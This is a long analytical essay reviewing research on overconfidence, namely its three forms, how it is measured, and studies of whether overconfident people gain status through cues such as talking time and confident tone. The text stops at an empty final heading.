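# Why overconfident people are rewarded with status and power

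## What overconfidence is and why its rewards are a puzzle

Overconfidence is a sincere belief about one's own ability, performance or knowledge that is more favourable, or more certain, than the facts warrant. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly as a source of bad decisions, and researchers have blamed it for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. Fewer studies examine how other people respond to it. Overconfident people often win more respect and influence than their abilities justify, and some go on to hold offices in which their mistakes harm others. Any explanation of how this happens has to start by defining overconfidence, because the term covers several errors that do not always occur together.

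### Three errors under one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in the research. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher relative to others than one does. Overprecision is being surer that one's belief is correct than the evidence allows.

One woman taking a ten-question quiz can make all three errors. She answers five questions correctly and believes she answered seven, so she overestimates by two. The rest of her group averaged six. She guesses that average correctly and believes she beat it by one, when she fell one short. Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the believed lead minus the true lead, which for her is 1 − (−1) = 2. She then estimates figures such as the length of the Nile, and for each she gives a range that she is 90% sure contains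 the true figure. Only half of her ranges do, so they are far too narrow for her level of certainty, which is overprecision.

A person can overestimate her score without overplacing herself. If she instead thinks the group averaged eight, she still overestimates her own score by two, but she correctly believes that she trails the group by one, so her overplacement is zero. If she thinks the group averaged nine, she still overestimates her own score but places herself too low relative to the group.

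Researchers had often treated these errors as interchangeable. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, although a separate literature on the "better-than-average effect" also studied overplacement. The most popular design asked people how sure they were that a particular answer was right. It could not distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of an answer is making both errors.

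Most studies of status measure overplacement by asking people to rank themselves against others and comparing their answers with the true ranking. This is a natural choice because status is also relative, but applying the results to overprecision requires separate evidence.

### Why hard and easy tasks produce opposite errors

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but underestimate how they rank against others. On easy tasks, they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to limited information. After a quiz, a person has imperfect information about her own score and even worse information about other people's. The worse her information, the closer a sensible guess stays to what she expected beforehand.

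In their model, a person expects an average score *m* before the quiz. Taking the quiz gives her a rough impression *y* of her own score, and her best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate of own score = α*m* + (1 − α)*y*

The weight α lies between zero and one, and is larger when her impression is less reliable. To guess how others did, she judges how hard the quiz was partly from her own result. If she knew her own score *x* exactly, her estimate for others would be β*m* + (1 − β)*x*, where β is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than from the quiz's difficulty. Her guess about others is therefore closer to *m* than her guess about herself is.

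Suppose *m* is 5, α is a quarter and β is a third. She can then misjudge both her score and her rank without being vain. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she estimates about 8 for herself and about 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score and believes she won. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, she estimates about 2 for herself and about 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score and believes she lost.

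Moore and Healy tested the idea on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
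| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Across the 18 quizzes, the two errors were negatively correlated (−0.64). The hard quizzes were so hard that almost nobody had room to underestimate their own score. This probably enlarges the overestimation in the bottom row, but it cannot explain the underplacement beside it.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73.1% of the time. This rate was 55.1% for ranges given before they saw a quiz and 85.6% for those given just after they took it. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to predict when overprecision should appear. They do show that participants who gave more precise estimates made smaller errors of estimation and placement, which is hard to reconcile with one underlying trait producing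 all three errors equally.

The best-known example of overplacement fits the pattern for easy tasks. In Ola Svenson's survey of students, described in Güner Gültekin and Akıncı's *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* (2025), 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes considered themselves more skilled than the median driver. Driving is easy for people who do it daily. Güner Gültekin and Akıncı's own experiment is harder for the theory to explain. They asked 414 students in Istanbul to guess an instructor's favourite songs, and the students both overestimated their accuracy and placed themselves above their classmates. The students got no feedback, so a difficult task may have felt easy to them. They may also have started with a good opinion of their ability to read people, which Moore and Healy's model can accommodate.

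If the direction of the error depends on the task, people may not have a stable tendency to be overconfident. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested the same people on different tasks and at different times, and compared several measures of overprecision. They found some stability, but the measures of overprecision agreed poorly with one another, and the evidence that overconfidence varies with the situation was more consistent. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. Using the statistical methods that psychologists apply to stable differences between people, they report a "core overconfidence" that all three kinds of overconfidence share and that persists over short and long periods. The findings conflict less than the conclusions do, because noisy measures can correlate only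 modestly with one another and still reflect something in common.

Genes seem to account for a small part of the differences in overconfidence between people. Tymula and colleagues (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and estimated heritability at about 19% for overestimation and 17% for overplacement. They attribute most of the remaining variation to each twin's individual environment, which in twin studies also includes measurement error. Whether overconfidence lasts matters for any argument about promotion, because an organisation that promotes people for being overconfident on one occasion will fill its upper ranks with overconfident people only if they stay that way.

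### Belief, bluff and calibration

Overconfidence in this sense is a sincere belief. If the woman in the example knows that she scored five and tells her group that she scored seven, she is bluffing. If she talks only about the questions she got right, that is deliberate self-presentation, which can mislead people without any false statement. In both cases her private belief may be accurate. An observer usually cannot tell these cases apart. Whether sincere belief makes an exaggeration more persuasive is a separate question.

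Researchers try to measure private belief by removing the audience and paying for accuracy. Moore and Healy's participants spread 100% of probability across the eleven possible scores on a quiz. Putting everything on the correct score earned $2, putting everything on a wrong one earned nothing, and the payment formula gave the highest expected payment to people who reported honest probabilities. A participant who inflated her score to look good would have lowered her expected payment. The sums were small, so sincerity isn't guaranteed, but these reports are much better evidence of belief than a boast made in front of colleagues.

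Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from knowledge. Someone who guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions she knows nothing about, and says she is 50% sure each time, is perfectly calibrated but useless as an adviser. An expert can know far more than her listeners and still claim too much certainty.

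### Status, power and two kinds of deference

Status is the respect and influence that others grant freely. Power is control over decisions and resources, usually through an office. The two often go together, but a senior engineer whom everyone consults may control no budget, and a manager whom nobody respects may decide who keeps a job. Overconfidence could lead to either, since colleagues might listen more to a person who thinks highly of herself, or a board might appoint her to a position that she keeps after the good impression has faded.

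People also defer for different reasons. They defer to dominant people out of fear, because those people can punish or humiliate them, and to prestigious people out of respect, usually because they think those people have skill or knowledge worth following. Only prestige produces status in the strict sense, since frightened people do not defer freely. Evidence that a group followed its most confident member is therefore not enough to show whether dominance or prestige was the cause. The difference also affects what should happen if the group discovers that the member is less able than it thought. Prestige should fall because it rests on a belief about skill, but a person whom others fear can be incompetent and still get her way.

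### Two ways of scoring overconfidence

The obvious way to score overconfidence is to subtract a person's actual performance from what they believe it to be. Another way is to measure how far their self-rating lies above or below the typical self-rating of people who performed equally well.

The two methods can give different results for the same person. Suppose that people who score 5 on a quiz typically believe they scored 6, and people who score 9 typically believe they scored 8. The woman who scored 5 and believed she scored 7 is overconfident by two points on subtraction and by one on the alternative method. A man who scored 9 and believed he scored 8.5 is underconfident by half a point on subtraction but overconfident by half a point on the alternative, because he rates himself higher than people with his score typically do.

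Parker and Stone (2013), in *Identifying the Effects of Unjustified Confidence versus Overconfidence*, compare the two approaches, calling the subtraction measure "overconfidence" and the other "unjustified confidence". The choice of measure can change what a study appears to show about the consequences of misplaced confidence. Subtraction tends to give high scores to people who perform badly, because they have more room to overestimate themselves. If these people then do poorly in life, their low ability may be the whole reason.

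The alternative method avoids that problem, but it cannot show whether a group as a whole is overconfident, because it compares people with one another. In *Thinking without knowing*, a study of unjustified confidence about blackjack strategy, participants' confidence on a knowledge test averaged 80.1%, and they got 62.0% of the answers right. By subtraction, they were overconfident by 18.1 points on average, and 114 of the 118 were overconfident to some degree. The alternative method keeps only the confidence that knowledge does not predict, so it gives some of the same people scores above zero and others scores below it.

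A high opinion of oneself may bring rewards whether or not it is inflated, which makes it harder to show that overconfidence itself is rewarded. *Enhanced versus simply positive*, by Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, proposes a stricter test that estimates the effects of self-rating and real ability on an outcome together. The test attributes a benefit to overconfidence only if the outcome improves with self-rating among people of equal ability and worsens with ability among people who rate themselves equally, since the more able of them are less overconfident. The second condition is hard to meet for status, because real ability normally earns some respect. Many findings that overconfidence raises status therefore support the more modest claim that, among equally able people, those who think better of themselves get more status.

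### The puzzle

Knowing their own abilities helps people choose goals they can reach and contests they can win. Someone who overrates her ability will enter contests she should avoid, and will spend time and money on losing them. We would expect these losses to correct her. But when Moore and Healy paid participants for accuracy and gave them full feedback after every quiz, they found no steady improvement over 18 rounds in how well participants estimated their scores. Parker and Stone caution that misplaced confidence does not always harm the person who has it. If it did only harm, it would be hard to explain why it is so common and why it persists.

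Researchers have proposed three answers: that it feels good, that it is a by-product of how people think, and that others reward it.

People may hold on to a flattering self-image because it is pleasant. Moore and Healy review studies that offer some support for this, in which people lower their estimates of their future performance as the task approaches, as one would expect if they enjoyed the belief while it was safe. But the pleasure does not make up for losing contests, and other work in the same review found that inflated expectations make failure more disappointing. It is also unclear why people who want to feel superior would rate themselves below others on hard tasks.

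Moore and Healy's model makes the by-product answer precise. People with limited information make reasonable guesses that err in predictable directions, and no one has to gain from the error. The model explains the reversal between hard and easy tasks well, but it doesn't explain overprecision, the most persistent of the three errors. It also implies that people who meet a balanced mix of hard and easy tasks should place themselves too low relative to others about as often as too high.

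If other people reward overconfidence, its benefits may outweigh the losses it causes. Experiments in which groups grant higher status to members who overplace themselves support this possibility. But overconfidence is not always rewarded. Moore and Healy cite research in which people who overestimated their status within a group, as distinct from their ability, risked ostracism and conflict. Rewards could also sustain overconfidence that they did not cause. A woman may overrate her driving or her judgement because she knows little about other people's, and then have no reason to revise the belief because her colleagues keep asking for her advice.

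## Evidence that overconfident people gain status in groups

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) argued in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* that people who overrate themselves gain status, and that the desire for status encourages people to overrate themselves. Of their six studies, three tested whether overconfident people gain status, two tested whether wanting status makes people overconfident, and one examined the behaviour that makes overconfident people look competent.

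### Pairs with a map and students in groups

In one study, Anderson and colleagues had 38 pairs of people place US cities on a map. Each person rated their own performance relative to others, and their partner rated that person's competence and status. The researchers measured overconfidence as the part of the self-rating that actual performance did not predict, which Parker and Stone call unjustified confidence.

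Partners thought better of overconfident people. Overconfidence correlated 0.36 with competence as the partner rated it and 0.26 with status, while real ability at the task correlated 0.39 and 0.33. Ability therefore predicted a good reputation only slightly better than overconfidence did. These figures are rough because only 76 people took part. The 95% confidence interval for overconfidence is about 0.15 to 0.54 for competence and about 0.04 to 0.46 for status, if we treat participants as independent, which two people in a pair are not.

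A pair working on a single task may not have long to find out who is good at it, so Anderson and colleagues also spent seven weeks following 243 MBA students who worked in groups. They measured overconfidence by asking the students which names and terms they recognised, including some that were made up. Such a test might list photons alongside the invented terms "plates of parallax" and "ultra-lipid". Students who claimed to know made-up items had higher status in their groups.

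Unlike in the map study, people taking this test don't rank themselves against others, so it comes closer to measuring overestimation than overplacement. It may also catch some bluffers, who tick names they don't recognise to look well read. But it seems to pick up more than bluffing, because among students who sat the international PISA school tests, those who overclaimed also tended strongly to overestimate their own performance.

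Neither study can show that overconfidence caused the higher status. People in high-status positions are especially prone to overrate themselves, partly because of their position. A student whose classmates already looked up to her for her earlier career might therefore claim to recognise more names. Sociability might also lead people both to think well of themselves and to get on well in groups.

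### How real skill gets into an overconfidence score

The map study's scoring is another weakness. It treats the part of a self-rating that the test score doesn't explain as overconfidence, but that part is pure overconfidence only if the test measures ability perfectly. Otherwise, it includes some real ability, and partners who respond only to skill will appear to respond to overconfidence.

The size of the problem can be worked out. Let *T* be a person's true ability, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Her self-rating is

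*S* = *aT* + *u*

where *a* is how closely self-ratings follow true ability, and *u* is everything else that affects them, including unjustified confidence. Her test score is

*X* = *T* + *e*

where *e* is the error in the test. Assume that *u* and *e* are unrelated to *T* and to each other. The test's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true ability, so the variance of *X* is 1/ρ.

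The best prediction of *S* from *X* multiplies the test score by the covariance of *S* and *X* divided by the variance of *X*, which comes to *a*ρ. The leftover part, which the researchers call overconfidence, is then

*R* = *S* − *a*ρ*X* = *a*(1 − ρ)*T* + *u* − *a*ρ*e*

*R* still contains true ability, because its covariance with *T* is *a*(1 − ρ), which is zero when the test is perfect (ρ = 1). In the map study the reliability was 0.66, so the covariance is 0.34*a*. The self-rating's covariance with true ability is *a*, so about a third of the link between people's self-views and their real ability remains in a score meant to exclude it. Partners may therefore have been detecting real skill that the test missed.

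To estimate how much of the result this could explain, suppose partners respond only to true ability. Their competence ratings correlated 0.39 with test scores, which implies a correlation of 0.39/√0.66, or about 0.48, with true ability. If self-ratings also have a variance of 1, the correlation between *R* and true ability is *a*(1 − ρ)/√(1 − *a*²ρ). Values of *a* between 0.55 and 0.6 are among the highest that researchers have reported. If *a* is 0.58, the correlation is about 0.22. Multiplying this by 0.48 gives 0.11, the correlation we would expect between overconfidence and competence ratings even if partners ignored confidence.

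| Correlation with | Competence, rated by partner | Status, rated by partner |
|---|---|---|
| Real ability (test score) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence, as reported | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Overconfidence, if partners respond only to true ability | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On these assumptions, error in the test accounts for about a third of the reported correlations. Even if people knew their own ability perfectly (*a* = 1), test error would produce correlations of only 0.28 and 0.24. It is therefore unlikely to explain the reported correlations entirely, but with so few participants this possibility cannot be ruled out for status, where the confidence interval includes 0.09.

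The calculation also leaves out skills that the test did not measure. A person might be good at working out a city's location from those of its neighbours, and know that she is, without scoring especially well on this set of cities. Her partner could notice that skill too. A longer version of the same test would reduce the random error but might not capture the missing skill.

Subtracting performance from self-rating does not solve the problem, because it tends to give less able people high scores. The covariance between *S* − *X* and true ability is *a* − 1, which is negative when *a* is below 1.

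Noisy tests have also misled researchers about whether overconfidence helps children learn. In earlier studies, highly overconfident children's performance declined less over the course of a memory task than that of less overconfident children. Hu, Zhao and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 30 children aged six to eight in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, but attributed it to how researchers select the children and to regression to the mean. A child who is unlucky in the first round looks overconfident because her score falls short of what she expected, and she will probably do relatively better in the next round because her luck changes.

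### An experiment with false praise

Random assignment can separate the effect of overconfidence from that of ability. In an experiment with 80 participants, Anderson and colleagues gave half of them false praise about their ability and gave their partners accurate feedback. The praised participants gained higher status. Because the praise was assigned at random, they did not differ systematically from the others in ability, including in skills a test would miss.

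The false praise also changed what participants believed, and nobody asked them to act more confidently than they felt. The experiment is therefore the 2012 paper's best evidence that overconfidence itself, not a skill or trait that goes with it, raises status.

However, the praise in this experiment only kept people as overconfident as they already were, while accurate feedback lowered their partners' self-ratings. A woman who has just learned that she did worse than she thought has some reason to defer to her partner, however he behaves. She may also be discouraged and speak less. Either reaction would raise his status even if his confidence did not impress her.

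Adding pairs in which nobody received feedback would help to separate these explanations. The comparison is still relevant to ordinary groups, where experience has often corrected some members but not others. But it may reflect the status people lose by receiving accurate feedback as much as the status people gain by being overconfident.

### Does wanting status make people overconfident?

If overconfidence brings status, we might expect people who want status most to overrate themselves more. Anderson and colleagues measured the desire for status in one study and manipulated it in another, and concluded that it promotes overconfidence. This would help explain why overconfidence is common, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence brings status.

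*Desire for Status Is Positively Associated With Overconfidence* (Mayiwar et al., 2026) repeated the study that measured the desire for status. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known, which makes it harder to publish only favourable results. People with a stronger desire for status were again more overconfident, but the relationship was less than half as strong, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28) compared with 0.42 in the original. With a different questionnaire for the desire for status, the coefficient was 0.31.

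The researchers then tried to show that the desire for status causes overconfidence. They put some participants in a competitive group setting and others in a cooperative one, expecting competition to make people want status more. It did, with a coefficient of 0.34, and people who wanted status more were also more overconfident, with a coefficient of 0.38. But competition had no direct effect on overconfidence. If both links were causal, competition should raise overconfidence by about 0.13 (0.34 × 0.38) through the desire for status, which is a small effect and easy to miss. The second link may also be only a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people to want status. People who think highly of themselves may want status because they think they deserve it.

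The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network of researchers that promotes reproducible research, lists only one replication of *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, by Mayiwar and colleagues, and records it as successful. That replication does not test whether other people reward overconfidence. The atlas may be missing some attempts, but the useful evidence from other researchers on whether overconfident people gain status comes from studies with different designs.

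### Popularity among schoolboys

Some psychologists expected any social benefit of overconfidence to fade as people got to know one another. To test this, researchers followed 894 boys aged 12 to 17 at a large private school in Australia across two school years, surveying them towards the end of each. The boys marked on a scale from 0 to 100 where they ranked among their peers in intelligence and sport. On average, they put themselves at 72 for intelligence and 70 for sport, when the true average had to be about 50.

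Noisy measures of ability can make overconfidence appear to have benefits it doesn't have, and the researchers tried to prevent this. They measured sporting ability with tests including a 40-metre sprint, an agility course, a jump and an endurance run, and intellectual ability with a reasoning test and school grades. Their statistical model treated each set of results as imperfect measures of a single underlying ability and adjusted for the error. In terms of the algebra above, they were trying to control for *T* instead of *X*.

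Each boy also named up to ten of his closest friends at the school, and the researchers used these lists to map the friendships in each year group. In the first survey, overconfident boys had a slightly worse social position. Those who overrated their intelligence were named as a friend by fewer boys, and those who overrated their sporting ability had a smaller share of mutual friendships. A year later, the boys who had overrated their sporting ability had improved their position. More boys named them as friends, and more pairs of their friends were friends with each other. Overrating one's intelligence predicted no change in popularity.

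This is better evidence than a single survey, since the overconfidence came before the gain in friends. If the boys who seemed overconfident had known about some talent that the tests missed, we would expect it to show up in later results, but sporting overconfidence did not predict any improvement in sporting ability. The researchers did not assign anyone to be overconfident, though, so something else about these boys might have made them popular. The gains appeared on three of the seven measures of friendship, and two of the three overlap, because a boy's total ties include the number of boys who named him.

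Popularity is also not the same as status, since a boy can have many friends who would never follow his advice. The researchers suggest that athletic ability may have mattered more than intelligence to social standing at this school, in which case boys who overrated their sporting ability may have seemed more confident overall. They add that friends have little reason to challenge each other's exaggerations, which might explain why the benefit appeared in sport even though classmates can easily see how good someone is at it.

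Earlier longitudinal studies gave more consistent results for social benefits than for mental health or motivation, but the benefits were mostly within work groups. In one classroom study, overconfident students gained nominations largely as people to ask for help with work or to do a project with. These nominations are close to status in the strict sense, since students were deferring to a classmate's supposed ability.

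Some of the older studies that found overconfidence hurts people socially used a measure that almost guaranteed this result. These studies counted people as overconfident for rating themselves more highly than their peers did. A man who has persuaded everyone that he is brilliant does not count as overconfident on this measure, because his peers agree with him. Only people whose exaggerations have failed to convince others score high, so it is not surprising that others think less of them.

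### Social class and the job interview

Overconfidence could also help explain why people from well-off families tend to stay at the top. In *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals*, Belmi, Neale and colleagues (2019) tested this in four studies with 152,661 people in total. They measured overplacement, partly because people who overplace themselves tend to show it in how they speak and behave.

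In a large field study of small-business owners in Mexico, people of higher social class were more overconfident. Belmi and colleagues found the same in the United States, where a stronger desire for high social rank partly explained the difference. In a preregistered study, people of higher class were more overconfident even on a task at which they did no better than anyone else. This helps rule out the possibility that better education made them both more able and more confident. Belmi and colleagues suggest that middle-class families and schools teach children to stand out and voice their opinions, while working-class families emphasize fitting in and knowing one's place.

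Other measures of overconfidence show a similar class difference. In PISA data from English-speaking countries, students from better-off families were more likely to claim to know concepts that do not exist. In an earlier survey of Canadian pension plan holders, which Belmi and colleagues review, people with more education and income were more certain of their answers to two investment questions.

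Belmi and colleagues then tested whether overconfident people make a better impression on others. Students took a trivia test and reported their social class, family income and parents' education, and a week later they returned for a videotaped mock job interview. More than 900 people recruited online each watched one of the videos and judged the applicant's competence, according to TherapyToronto's *Study looks at effects of social class on confidence*. Students of higher class were more overconfident, though they had done no better on the trivia test on average. The more overconfident students struck the judges as more competent and more worth hiring.

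The judges did not know the applicants and had no stake in the outcome, so the study measured first impressions. But first impressions matter in hiring, where a single interview can decide who gets a position and the power that comes with it.

The study is good evidence that overconfident students made a better impression on the judges, but weaker evidence that their overconfidence was the reason. The researchers did not manipulate the students' confidence, and students from richer families may also have had more interview practice, a more polished accent or a larger vocabulary. The judges could have responded to any of these. A trivia test does not measure such traits, though some of them are useful at work.

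### Groups whose members already knew each other

The clearest null result comes from Brand and Mesoudi (2019), *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*. They recruited 30 groups of five people from sports clubs, volunteer organisations, businesses, bands and chess clubs in Cornwall, England. Participants were 46 on average, and many had known each other for some time.

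Each person first answered 40 two-choice questions alone, on subjects such as geography, art history and the weight of animals, and estimated their own score. The group then discussed the same questions and had to agree on every answer. Afterwards the members voted in secret for one of them to represent the group in a bonus round, and the group whose representative did best won £500. They also rated one another on prestige, dominance, likeability and influence over the discussion. Brand and Mesoudi had registered their predictions in advance, including one that overconfident people would seem more dominant.

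Overconfidence predicted neither prestige nor dominance, and it did not reliably predict who won the vote. Members with an established role, such as team captain or administrator, were rated higher on both prestige and dominance, but quiz scores had no clear relationship to either. Rank in these groups therefore seems to have come from the group's history and activities, and to have changed little during an hour of trivia.

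The members still voted for people who had done well on the individual quiz, although nobody had seen the scores. They could apparently tell from the discussion who knew the answers. But they were less likely to choose women, whose scores were no lower than men's. Brand and Mesoudi speculate that women's lower average confidence might partly explain this result, which they had not predicted.

Their null result for overconfidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the statistical models also controlled for how much influence each member had during the discussion. If overconfident people gain status by speaking up and swaying the group, controlling for influence removes much of the effect the researchers were looking for. Influence strongly predicted who won the vote. The estimate for overconfidence was also imprecise, at 0.24 with an 89% interval from −0.23 to 0.69, which is consistent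 with a moderate advantage or none.

In studies by other researchers, overconfident people were keener to pursue leadership positions and preferred to do so by dominating others rather than earning prestige. In a field study of supervisors and their subordinates, overconfidence was associated, through dominance, with better expected prospects of advancement. If this holds generally, some of the apparent status in studies of overconfidence may be deference out of fear.

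The results in Cornwall and the map study may also differ because of what people could observe. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) point out in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* that Anderson and colleagues obtained their results in settings where other people were unlikely to discover a person's real ability. In Cornwall, members had to argue for each answer in front of people who knew them, with money depending on whom they chose. Under those conditions, they picked the people who knew most, and misplaced confidence brought no clear advantage.

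## How observers mistake confidence for ability

Colleagues cannot see how highly a woman rates her own judgement, so overrating it can bring her status only if it changes her behaviour, for example by making her speak sooner or more firmly. They then have to take this behaviour as a competence cue, a visible sign of ability, and defer to her because they think she is capable.

The process by which overconfidence leads to status can fail at any step. An overconfident person might be too shy to show her confidence, or her colleagues might see through it. They might also think she is able but still prefer to follow someone they like better.

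### Which behaviours made people look competent

In the fourth study of their 2012 paper, Anderson and colleagues examined how overconfident people behave and how observers interpret that behaviour. They divided 120 people into groups of four and had them guess weights from photographs. The researchers knew the correct weights, so they could measure each person's actual skill. They also coded ten behaviours for each person and collected ratings from the other group members, student judges and 300 judges recruited online.

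They analysed the results using a method based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly. The method measures how closely each cue correlates with the hidden trait and with observers' judgements. Observers can go wrong by relying on a cue unrelated to the trait, or by overlooking one that is related to it.

People seemed more competent when they talked more, used a firmer tone and offered more relevant information. Each behaviour correlated with perceived competence at above 0.50. Overconfident people showed most of the cues that observers used, while actual competence at the task predicted none of them. Observers could have used the cues to work out who was overconfident, but treated them as signs of skill.

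Observers seem to have judged people by how they took part in the task. They did not rely on explicit boasts, so a member who just said she was good at guessing weights would have gained little.

In this task, people who offered relevant information were not better guessers, though it seems sensible to respect people for offering it. A man might make the true and relevant point that a camera held low makes things look bigger, without knowing how much to adjust his guess.

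The finding that real competence predicted none of the cues is less certain than it sounds. A study of 120 people will often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.25, and any error in the skill test would make a real link look weaker. The task probably mattered too. People find it hard to explain why something looks like 80 kilos and not 70, so group members had little to judge by except one another's manner.

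### Experiments on the confidence heuristic

Observers may be using the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident person is more likely to be right. Results from the weight-guessing groups cannot isolate the effect of this rule, because confident people may differ from others in many ways. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested the rule with imaginary financial advisers who differed in confidence but were right equally often.

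In each of three experiments, college students evaluated two advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. Suppose there were 24 stocks and each adviser correctly predicted the direction of 16. An adviser who said he was 67% sure of each prediction would be well calibrated, while one who said he was 90% sure would lead clients to expect 21 or 22 correct predictions.

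Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. About two thirds said they would rather hire him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which described the work before it was published. Confidence affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed to the students and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions the students thought the advisers had made.

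The evidence is mixed on whether careful thinkers are less likely to mistake confidence for ability. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard had, if anything, a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, which may explain some of the disagreement.

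The students in Price and Stone's study judged fictional advisers and had no money at stake. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, paid pairs of students to reach good decisions together. They were testing the confidence heuristic, which Thomas and McFadyen had introduced for people who want the same outcome but have different information. If both people speak as confidently as their information warrants, they can usually make the better choice by following whoever is more confident, even if neither can explain their reasons.

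In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a criminal from nine photographs. Each student had a facial composite of the kind police make from witness descriptions, and could not see their partner's. On most trials, one partner's composite closely resembled one of the suspects and the other's resembled none. Each partner had the better composite on some of the trials. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40p each if both chose the right suspect, 20p each if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they chose differently.

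The second experiment replaced faces with shapes, and 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The third used shapes again with 78 students, some of whom talked face to face while others sent instant messages from separate rooms. In all three experiments, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each decision.

| Experiment | Confidence, better-informed partner | Confidence, worse-informed partner | Both chose as the better-informed partner's evidence suggested | Both chose another option |
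|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 69.7 | 57.2 | 60.9% | 31.9% |
| Shapes | 83.9 | 67.7 | 85.8% | 7.9% |
| Shapes, in person or by message | 81.9 | 70.7 | 84.8% | 9.6% |

Better-informed partners were more confident and usually got their way. Pulford and colleagues counted the last column as cases in which the worse-informed partner had persuaded the other. This probably overstates how often that happened in the face experiment. When people in a pilot study saw the good composites alone, they chose the intended face only about 73% of the time, so some better-informed partners may have been arguing for the wrong face.

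In the third experiment, better-informed partners were the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials. People who suggested an answer first more often were also more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.4 whether their evidence was strong or weak. Simply speaking first had no reliable effect, and the first speaker was often just asking what the other person thought. Pairs who typed did about as well as pairs who met, so a confident face or voice does not seem to be necessary. But among worse-informed partners, those who prevailed most often scored higher on dominance and lower on openness.

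Confidence was a good guide in these experiments but a poor one in the weight-guessing groups, perhaps largely because the studies were designed differently. Pulford and colleagues gave each person strong evidence on some trials and weak evidence on others, and people's confidence rose and fell with the strength of the evidence. Anderson and colleagues compared different people, some of whom may sound surer than others regardless of what they know. Someone who hears a stranger say he is certain cannot tell whether the stranger has unusually good evidence or always talks that way.

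The confidence heuristic has most influence over people who are poorly placed to check whether a speaker's confidence is justified. *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) reports nine experiments using everyday expressions of confidence and doubt. People relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure themselves. They also saw more confident speakers as more competent, but liked them less if they were too confident.

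### Talking time and leadership

Talking time, one of the strongest cues in the weight-guessing groups, also predicts who becomes an informal leader. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (2020), MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues found that people who spoke more in small groups were more likely to emerge as leaders, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. MacLaren wrote in *Speaking Time and Leadership* (2021) that these leaders are not necessarily the most qualified, and that decades of research have found that speaking time predicts whether others will see someone as a leader better than intelligence or knowledge of the subject does.

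Brief elections show the same pattern. In *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange*, researchers had 176 groups of three choose a leader within four minutes. The leaders said about 0.6 standard deviations more in total than the other members and were somewhat more likely to start the conversation. They had also been more eager to lead, so some may have talked more because they wanted the role.

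Talking early seems to matter most. In the online teams described in *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, people's share of the talking in the first fifth of a session accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often others chose them as leader, compared with about 9% for their share in each of the third and fourth fifths. Similarly, Pulford and colleagues found that people who suggested an answer first were more persuasive.

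The causation could run the other way, since a group that already respects someone may ask her more questions and wait longer for her answers. MacLaren and colleagues used a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of talking from the traits and assigned roles that might lead people to talk, but as the technology news site Silicon Canals points out, such a method cannot account for everything that happens in a live conversation. The online teams offer some further evidence against reverse causation, because people the researchers assigned to lead did not talk significantly more than others. That evidence is limited, since a group may not respect someone just because she was assigned to lead.

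Talking time may also be a proxy for other things that make people seem like leaders. In PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders*, MacLaren suggested that interruptions, posture or changes in vocal pitch might matter, or that researchers have not yet found a good way to measure the content of what people say. Listeners may also treat the same amount of talk differently depending on who is speaking. In *Signaling with babble*, a 2025 study of 38 teams on a simulated Everest climb, Andrew Loignon and colleagues also found that people who spoke more seemed more like leaders. They suggested that gender differences in who emerges as leader may partly come from how listeners interpret speech.

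These studies of leadership were not designed to measure overconfidence. To link their findings to it, we have to assume that overconfident people talk more in other groups, as they did in the weight-guessing groups. That is plausible, but many people talk a lot only because they are sociable.

### When following confidence makes sense

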